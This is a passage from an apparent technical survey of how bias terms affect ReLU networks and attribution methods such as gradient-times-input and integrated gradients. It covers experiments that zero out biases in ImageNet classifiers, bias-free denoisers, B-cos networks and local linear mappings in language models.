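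Training also fits the weights and biases together, so neither part was trained to classify on its own. The losses show that this network relies on its offset, but not how well a network trained without one could do.

### Setting every bias to zero

Grabska-Barwińska set the biases to zero in more than 20 ImageNet classifiers from Lucid, a software package for visualizing networks. Every network whose accuracy collapsed used batch normalization. The six networks without it were AlexNet, CaffeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and two versions of InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet). Five of these lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The exception is CaffeNet in the main text but the Caffe version of InceptionV1 in the supplement.

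The running means may explain why batch normalization makes such a difference. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum lies between 8 and 12, and the normalization subtracts a mean of 10. The neuron is then on for some images and off for others. Without the subtraction it is on for all of them, so its gate no longer distinguishes one image from another. The collapse shows that the trained weights depend on these constants, though retraining can adapt the weights to work without them.

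In the six networks without batch normalization, Grabska-Barwińska compared the 1,000 class scores before and after removing the biases, and found that the new scores were close to the old ones multiplied by a single factor below 1. Such a factor leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged but brings their softmax probabilities closer together. For example, if the top two logits differ by 2, the class with the larger one gets 88% of their combined probability. Multiplying the logits by 0.8 lowers this to 83%.

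Both this survey and that of Chen and colleagues include VGG-19. Its offset is a substantial part of the class score in early layers, yet zeroing its biases hardly affects its accuracy. The two studies may have used different trained copies and different input coding, but the results are compatible either way. Subtracting the offset leaves g·x with the original gates, whereas zeroing the biases lets the gates change and produces a new linear part, which can rank the classes almost as the full network did even if the original linear part could not.

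Another of Grabska-Barwińska's experiments turns out to be a version of the same test. She multiplied all pixel values by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 while keeping the normalization statistics fixed. In a ReLU network, multiplying the input by 100 has the same effect as dividing every bias by 100 and then multiplying the output by 100. This follows from positive homogeneity in the inputs and biases together:

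f(100x, b) = 100 f(x, b/100)

Multiplying every output by the same positive factor doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so a network that classifies well with its biases near zero should also classify well when the pixels are 100 times as large. VGG-16, VGG-19 and one version of InceptionV1 did. AlexNet and CaffeNet were less robust to scaling, although they have no batch normalization. They use local response normalization, which divides each neuron's output by a function of the outputs of neighbouring channels, so the identity does not hold for them. InceptionV1 also uses it, but Grabska-Barwińska suspects that its different normalization settings make it less sensitive to scale.

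### Denoisers outside their training range

In image denoising, the offset is small on familiar inputs and large on unfamiliar ones. A denoising network receives a noisy image y and outputs an estimate of the clean image. Each output pixel has its own local affine map, so the whole output is

f(y) = A y + o

where A is a matrix with one gradient per row and o is a vector with one offset per pixel. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the length of o as they increased the noise. They trained networks on noise with standard deviations of up to 30, 55 or 100, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255.

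Within the training range the offset was small and grew only slightly with the noise, so the linear part did most of the denoising. Beyond that range the offset grew sharply, the networks removed far less noise than the images contained, and their output images became much worse. The same happened in four architectures: DnCNN (a plain convolutional network with one long skip connection), a recurrent network, a UNet that works at several resolutions, and a simplified DenseNet.

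For a given image and noise pattern, the growth must eventually stop, just as the offset eventually stops changing along a ray from zero. The sharp growth comes from the new regions that the noisier images enter. Training included no images with that much noise, so it did not directly keep the offsets in those regions small.

The offset and the errors grow together in the measurements, but this alone does not establish that one causes the other. Mohan and colleagues write that the pattern suggests the biases may cause the errors, and they test this by building denoisers without biases.

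A later experiment changes the offset in a network that keeps its biases. In *Adaptive Denoising via GainTuning*, Mohan, Vincent and colleagues (2021) adjust a trained denoiser to a single noisy image by multiplying each channel's weights and bias by one number, the channel's gain. They tested a DnCNN trained on noise levels up to 55. At a noise level of 80, adjusting the gains raised the average image quality on 12 images from 18.48 to 24.57 decibels (higher is better). A network trained on noise levels up to 100 reached 24.88 decibels.

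The adjustment also reduced the constant. This fits the idea that the growing constant causes the errors, but the gains change the linear part too, so the experiment does not separate the two effects. The paper reporting the experiment nevertheless calls the growth of the constant the "primary culprit", citing the 2019 paper, which is more cautious about the measurements.

### Newer models

These measurements date from 2019 to 2023 and come from vision models that are small or old by current standards. *SpecXAI* (2023) also reports a significant contribution from the biases in small networks built around autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it. There seem to be no comparable measurements of the ReLU offset in newer, larger models.

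Golden (2025) points out in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* that many language models with public weights use linear layers without biases. He studied several model families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, with up to 70 billion parameters. Like vision transformers, these models contain attention, normalization and curved activation functions, so the ordinary gradient times the input does not reproduce their output even without biases.

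Much like Mehri and colleagues, Golden held the attention weights, the normalization divisors and the curved factors of the activation functions constant while computing the derivatives. The resulting matrices, multiplied by the input, reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million in 32-bit arithmetic. The match holds only at the input for which he computed the matrices, not in a region around it. In such a model, the gap between the output and ordinary gradient-times-input comes from the curved operations, so its size would not measure the effect of bias parameters.

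## Networks built without biases

Several groups have trained networks without biases, so that the gradient-times-input scores sum to the output by design. Researchers can use these networks to measure how much biases contribute to accuracy and to test whether an exact sum improves an explanation.

### What has to go

The offset is zero in every region only if every layer, including the output layer, has no bias. Batch normalization must also remove both β and the running mean, leaving only the multiplication by γ/√(var + ε). Mohan and colleagues made both changes in their denoisers. Hesse and colleagues instead used a ResNet-50 variant without normalization layers.

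In normalization layers that compute the mean from the current image, Böhle and colleagues had to remove only the additive term β from their B-cos networks. But these layers also divide by the image's own standard deviation, so doubling the image no longer doubles the output. The scores sum to the output only if the divisor is treated as a constant when computing the gradient, as Böhle and colleagues do.

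Removing the biases does not guarantee that ordinary gradient-times-input scores sum to the output, because other parts of the network can break positive homogeneity. *Classification-Denoising Networks* (Thiry and Guth, 2024) describes a single network that classifies and denoises images. Its convolutions have no biases, but it uses a smooth relative of the ReLU and a normalization that divides by the current image's standard deviation, so the scores will not in general sum to its output.

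### Integrated gradients become gradient times input

In a bias-free ReLU network, each region is a cone, so the points between zero and an input x have the same gates as x. The gradient is therefore constant along the path from a zero baseline to x. Its average is g, so integrated gradients gives feature i the score x_i g_i.

Hesse and colleagues prove more generally that integrated gradients equals gradient-times-input divided by k for functions with f(ax) = aᵏ f(x), where k is at least 1. This is because the gradient at tx is tᵏ⁻¹ times the gradient at x, and the average of tᵏ⁻¹ for t between 0 and 1 is 1/k. For x1·x2 at (1, 1), where k = 2, gradient-times-input gives each feature 1 and integrated gradients gives each 1/2.

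With its biases set to zero, the small network becomes

2 ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

At (2, 1) both methods now give 2 and 3, whereas integrated gradients gave 2/3 and 7/3 with the biases in place. DeepLIFT with a zero reference also gives 2 and 3, because every neuron outputs zero in the reference run and the multiplier at a ReLU is therefore ReLU(z)/z, which is the gate. The two completeness targets, f(x) and f(x) − f(0), are also equal because f(0) is zero.

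Because of this equality, integrated gradients also has the weaknesses of gradient-times-input. In a network with biases, its scores usually change gradually as the input crosses a boundary. Without biases, every boundary extends back to zero, so the paths from zero to two inputs on either side of a boundary stay on opposite sides, and the scores can jump at any boundary, as they do for ReLU(x1 − x2) near (5, 5).

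Networks without biases can still saturate. For positive features, x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) computes the minimum of x1 and x2. At (1, 3), x2 has a score of zero, although setting it to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. Hesse and colleagues correctly list sensitivity among the properties of their method, but sensitivity only covers inputs that differ from the baseline in a single feature.

### Accuracy

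Hesse and colleagues trained three ImageNet classifiers with and without biases. Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the five highest logits. The last two columns give the average relative difference between gradient-times-input and integrated gradients from a zero baseline. All figures are percentages:

| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Difference between methods with biases | Difference without |
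|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21 | 78.54 | 79.0 | 1.2 |
| VGG-16 | 90.44 | 90.25 | 97.8 | 0.4 |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56 | 91.12 | 93.8 | 0.0 |

The small differences that remain without biases come from approximating the integral with a finite number of steps. Hesse and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal. That is fair for VGG-16, but the ResNet variant's error rate rises by about one fifth, from 7.44% to 8.88%.

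These losses are far smaller than the 19 to 26 percentage points that Wang and colleagues measured when they dropped the offset from trained networks. When a network is trained without biases, its weights can adjust to their absence. Hesse and colleagues suspect that such networks learn some form of averaging within layers that compensates for the missing biases.

Results from Böhle and colleagues suggest that the cost can be higher. They report how far each B-cos network is from a conventional network with biases, and how far it is from one trained without them. Working back from these differences gives the following ImageNet accuracies in percent, counting only the top prediction:

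| Network | Conventional, with biases | Conventional, without biases | Loss | B-cos, without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 70.4 | 69.6 | 0.8 | 69.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 68.4 | 1.4 | 68.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 73.5 | 2.6 | 75.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4 | 70.1 | 7.3 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 73.4 | 4.9 | 76.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 71.4 | 5.7 | 76.6 |
| DenseNet-201 | 76.9 | 75.3 | 1.6 | 75.6 |

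Böhle and colleagues write that biases improve accuracy only slightly, which is hard to reconcile with the 7.3 points that ResNet-101 loses without them. Part of the gap may come from differences in training, because the figures with biases were published for a software library's models. The loss also does not grow steadily with depth. The B-cos networks also have no biases but stay within two points of the conventional ones, so a network without biases need not lose much accuracy.

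### What one backward pass makes affordable

Because the two methods give the same scores, using gradient-times-input saves computation. Integrated gradients took about 128 gradient evaluations to converge in experiments by Hesse and colleagues, while gradient-times-input takes one. The saving matters most when training uses the scores, for example to penalize a network for relying on unwanted features.

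Hesse and colleagues tested this on a health survey of 13,000 people, using 118 medical attributes to predict whether each person would be alive ten years later. They trained on 200 random samples of 100 people each, with a penalty that favoured concentrating the scores on a few attributes. Gradient-times-input in a bias-free network gave better predictions than the other methods that need only one gradient.

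Expected gradients, which estimates integrated gradients from randomly chosen baselines, needed about 32 baselines per example to match it and did slightly better with more. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 32 baselines made each training step about 130 times slower.

### What a bias-free network cannot compute

With a single input feature, positive homogeneity means that the network's value at 1 determines its output for all positive inputs, and its value at −1 determines its output for all negative ones. Its graph is therefore two straight lines that meet at the origin, however many layers and neurons it has. It cannot represent the threshold ReLU(x − 10) or the saturating function 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its best approximation of x² between 0 and 1 is a straight line through the origin, with a maximum error of 0.17.

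With enough neurons, an ordinary ReLU network can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs. ReLU networks without biases lack this property, which is called universal approximation.

Steinwart (2019), in *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations*, studied the same restriction at the start of training, when many networks have all their biases at zero. With zero biases and a single input feature between 0 and 1, a network with one hidden layer is linear on the data, and on average half of its neurons are off for every example. Training can move the biases later, but in his experiments networks with 16, 128 and 1,024 neurons all failed to learn a function with a kink at 1/3 within 250 passes through the data. When he spread the neurons' initial kinks over the interval, the two larger networks learned it.

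With several input features, a bias-free network's output can vary freely with the input's direction, but along any one direction it is proportional to the input's length. A network with one hidden layer is more restricted, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z and so f(x) − f(−x) is always a linear function of x.

A second hidden layer removes that restriction. For example, f(x) = ReLU(x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2)) outputs 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (1, 0), (0, 1) and the negatives of all three points. The difference f(x) − f(−x) is therefore 1 at (1, 1) but 0 at (1, 0) and (0, 1). It is not linear, because a linear function's value at (1, 1) would equal the sum of its values at the other two points.

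At an all-zero input, every logit is zero and the softmax gives all classes the same probability. Böhle and colleagues train with a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, so a logit of zero would give each class a probability of 1/2. They therefore add the constant log(1/(C − 1)) to each of the C logits, which lowers this default probability to 1/C. The constant is the same for every class and input, so it never affects which class ranks first.

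### Why images suffer less

Changing a photograph's contrast usually doesn't change which object it shows, so an image classifier loses little by ignoring the length of its input vector. Hesse and colleagues multiplied the ImageNet test images by factors below 1. The ordinary AlexNet's accuracy dropped sharply, while the bias-free version's did not change. Homogeneity guarantees that the bias-free network's predicted classes stay the same, although it becomes less confident in them.

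What counts as lower contrast depends on how the pixels are coded. If the preprocessing subtracts an average colour, zero represents that colour, so the guarantee covers images that fade towards it rather than towards black.

For other data, the magnitude of the input may be essential. A bias-free network that receives a patient's temperature as its only feature can't recognize a fever, because it assigns 37 and 40 degrees to the same class. Hesse and colleagues found that removing the biases had almost no effect on the health survey, but its attributes were one-hot encoded, with a separate input for each category. If an attribute has an input for every category, those inputs always sum to 1, which gives the network a constant it can use in place of a bias.

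### Denoisers

Proportionality between input and output helps most in denoising. Mohan and colleagues found that the offsets of ordinary denoisers grow sharply when the noise exceeds the training range. They then retrained all four architectures without additive constants, using the same 400 photographs, and tested both versions of each on 68 others.

Within the range of noise used in training, the two versions did about equally well. Beyond it, the ordinary networks failed, while the bias-free ones still worked well, even at more than ten times the strongest noise in training. In one pair trained only on noise with a standard deviation of up to 10, the bias-free network still produced a good image at a noise level of 90.

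Homogeneity explains part of this. Suppose y is an image x plus noise n with a standard deviation of 100. Then

f(x + n) = 10 f(x/10 + n/10)

so the network handles the image as it would handle one with a tenth of the contrast and a noise level of only 10. The noise is now familiar, although the faint image may not be. Mohan and colleagues argue similarly that a denoiser should map noisy images onto a set that contains every rescaled version of a clean image, and therefore also zero. They acknowledge that their observations do not fully explain why the networks generalize so well.

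The comparison is stronger evidence about the biases than the growth of the offset alone, because only the constants differ between the two designs. However, bias-free networks trained to remove both blur and noise generalized to new noise levels but not to new amounts of blur. Blurring an image more does not multiply it by a number, so homogeneity does not help there.

Without an offset, the gradients also describe the whole calculation for a given image, because each output pixel is a sum of the input pixels weighted by those gradients. In the examples that Mohan and colleagues examined, the weights sum to one, cover a larger area as the noise increases, and mostly stop at the edges of objects.

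### A constant input brings the offset back

A bias-free network can compute everything a network with biases can if one of its inputs always equals 1, because that input can take the place of the biases. The constant input's gradient-times-input score then equals the offset in the original network, which is the output minus the sum of the scores. For the small network at (2, 1), the scores for x1, x2 and the constant input are 2, 3 and −4.5, which sum to the output of 0.5.

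Integrated gradients now depends on the baseline value of the constant input. If all three inputs are zero at the baseline, the scores are again 2, 3 and −4.5. If the constant input stays at 1, the scores are 2/3, 7/3 and 0, as in the original network, and sum to 3, the difference between the network's output at the input and at the baseline.

The constant is harder to notice when it comes from the pixel encoding. Böhle and colleagues encode each pixel as six numbers, its red, green and blue values r, g and b together with 1 − r, 1 − g and 1 − b, so that dark pixels can contribute and the direction of the weights can identify a colour. But r and 1 − r always sum to 1, so giving them equal nonzero weights adds a constant to a neuron's input, which acts as a bias.

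Suppose a network takes a single pixel encoded as two channels, r and 1 − r, and outputs their sum. At r = 0.3 the channels have scores of 0.3 and 0.7, so the pixel's total score is 1, which equals the output. But the output is 1 whatever the pixel's colour.

Böhle and colleagues noticed that some B-cos networks used the edges of the image as another source of constants. The edges raised the logits of all classes, and the object then lowered the logits of the wrong ones. The explanations accurately reflected this, so they highlighted image borders instead of objects. The effect disappeared when Böhle and colleagues subtracted the average explanation over all classes. They also prevented it by changing the training targets so that training did less to push down the logits of the wrong classes.

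B-cos vision transformers still add a constant to each patch, a trained vector that marks the patch's position. Scores for the image alone therefore do not sum to the output.

### Does an exact sum improve the explanation?

Hesse and colleagues compared attribution methods on AlexNet by replacing pixels with a blurred version of the image. In the first two tests, they kept only pixels with positive scores or only those with negative scores, blurred these in turn from the weakest to the strongest, and recorded the logit of the correct class. In the other two, they ignored the signs and measured accuracy while they either kept or blurred the highest-scoring pixels. Each number summarizes a whole curve:

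| AlexNet | Method | Keep positive (higher is better) | Keep negative (lower is better) | Keep strongest (higher is better) | Blur strongest (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With biases | Integrated gradients | 7.57 | 1.67 | 25.22 | 11.12 |
| With biases | Gradient | 3.62 | 3.88 | 20.78 | 11.82 |
| With biases | Random | 3.68 | 3.68 | 14.12 | 14.10 |
| Without biases | Integrated gradients | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.79 | 11.68 |
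| Without biases | Gradient-times-input | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.83 | 11.68 |
| Without biases | Gradient | 3.87 | 4.34 | 19.75 | 11.25 |
| Without biases | Random | 3.81 | 3.81 | 13.52 | 13.50 |

In the bias-free network, gradient-times-input matches integrated gradients, as proved, and scores better than the plain gradient in three of the four tests. Hesse and colleagues give no result for gradient-times-input on the AlexNet with biases, so their table does not show whether removing the biases improved it. Integrated gradients scored better on the network with biases than on the bias-free one in all four tests, although scores from different networks are only roughly comparable.

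Grabska-Barwińska applied the same method to a network before and after removing its biases. She started from trained versions of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and shrank the biases every 200 training steps, while training the weights to reproduce the original outputs. In ResNet-50, the biases included the β and running mean of each batch normalization layer. Abruptly setting ResNet-50's biases to zero had destroyed its performance, but with gradual removal it recovered more than 99% of its original accuracy. VGG-16 recovered its full accuracy.

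In VGG-16 the maps hardly changed, and the activity contributions before and after correlated above 0.95 in every layer. In ResNet-50 the maps changed a great deal, with correlations as low as about 0.3 in the first convolutional layer. For a photograph of a gazelle, each layer's contributions now summed to the class score of 20.2, whereas many layers previously had negative sums.

Her explanation for the negative sums is that biases let a network transmit a value with its sign reversed. For example, 10 − ReLU(10 − x) equals x for every x below 10. At x = 3, the neuron outputs 7 and its activity contribution is −7, but the output bias adds 10, so the network's output is 3 and rises with x. Without biases, a single neuron can pass on a positive value only with a positive weight.

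Accordingly, removing the biases improved the signed maps of most hidden layers, but not those of the top two, which were already the best. When she took absolute values, removing the biases improved neither the best maps nor the gradient-times-input map of the pixels. She concludes that completeness is not essential for interpretability.

The two sets of results are compatible. Hesse and colleagues compare methods within one network, and their method's clearest advantage over the plain gradient is in the tests that use signs. Grabska-Barwińska compares networks and also finds the benefit mainly in the signs. Her test controls for the smoothness of a map, while Hesse and colleagues blur pixels and compare with random scores, which are not smooth.

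B-cos networks provide further evidence that an exact sum does not make a map useful. A number B controls how strongly each neuron shrinks its output when its weights and input point in different directions, and with B = 1 there is no shrinking. Böhle and colleagues trained bias-free networks on CIFAR-10 with B between 1 and 2.5. They combined images of different classes into a grid and measured how much of the positive score for a class fell on the image of that class. This share rose substantially with B, while accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.4%. The scores summed to the output at every value of B, so the improvement must come from how the weights align with the image.

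### Language models

In language models whose linear layers have no biases, the scores sum to the output only with Golden's correction, which holds parts of the calculation constant. He tested it with the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". The error was about one in a thousand in 16-bit arithmetic and smaller in 32-bit arithmetic.

Three kinds of operation need this correction. The first is normalization. These models divide each vector by the square root of its mean squared entry, and as with other such quotients, the gradient-times-input scores sum to zero. For the vector (3, 4), the divisor is 3.54 and the first entry becomes 0.85, but the scores of the two inputs for that entry are 0.54 and −0.54. If the gradient treats the divisor as a constant, the scores are 0.85 and 0.

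Holding the attention weights constant makes attention linear, but the scores then leave out any effect a token (a word or part of a word) has on those weights. A token that affects a layer only by changing the weights gets a score of zero there.

Smooth activation functions are the remaining obstacle. The Swish function multiplies z by a gate, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), that rises gradually from 0 to 1. Swish is not homogeneous, although Golden describes it that way. Doubling its input from 1 to 2 more than doubles its output, from 0.73 to 1.76. It becomes linear only when the gate is held at its current value.

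Llama 3 also multiplies the result of Swish by a second weighted sum of the same inputs. Golden holds the whole Swish term constant there, while Mehri and colleagues, in their work on vision transformers, divide the credit equally between the two factors. The difference is easy to see for the function Swish(x1)·x2 at (1, 2), where the output is 1.46:

| Derivatives used | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
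|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.86 | 1.46 | 3.32 |
| Swish term held constant | 0 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Gate held constant, credit halved | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.46 |

Both corrections give the exact output, but one assigns x1 a contribution and the other assigns it none. In a ReLU network, the gradient is the true local effect of each feature, but here the corrected derivatives depend on which factors the researcher chooses to hold constant.

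Golden used the corrected derivatives to build one matrix for each token of the prompt, and found that a few patterns account for most of each matrix's effect. Many of these patterns correspond to words such as "bridge" and "highway", or to plausible next words such as "most". He expects the matrices to be very different even for slightly different inputs, so they describe how the model arrived at its output but don't predict what it would do if a word changed.
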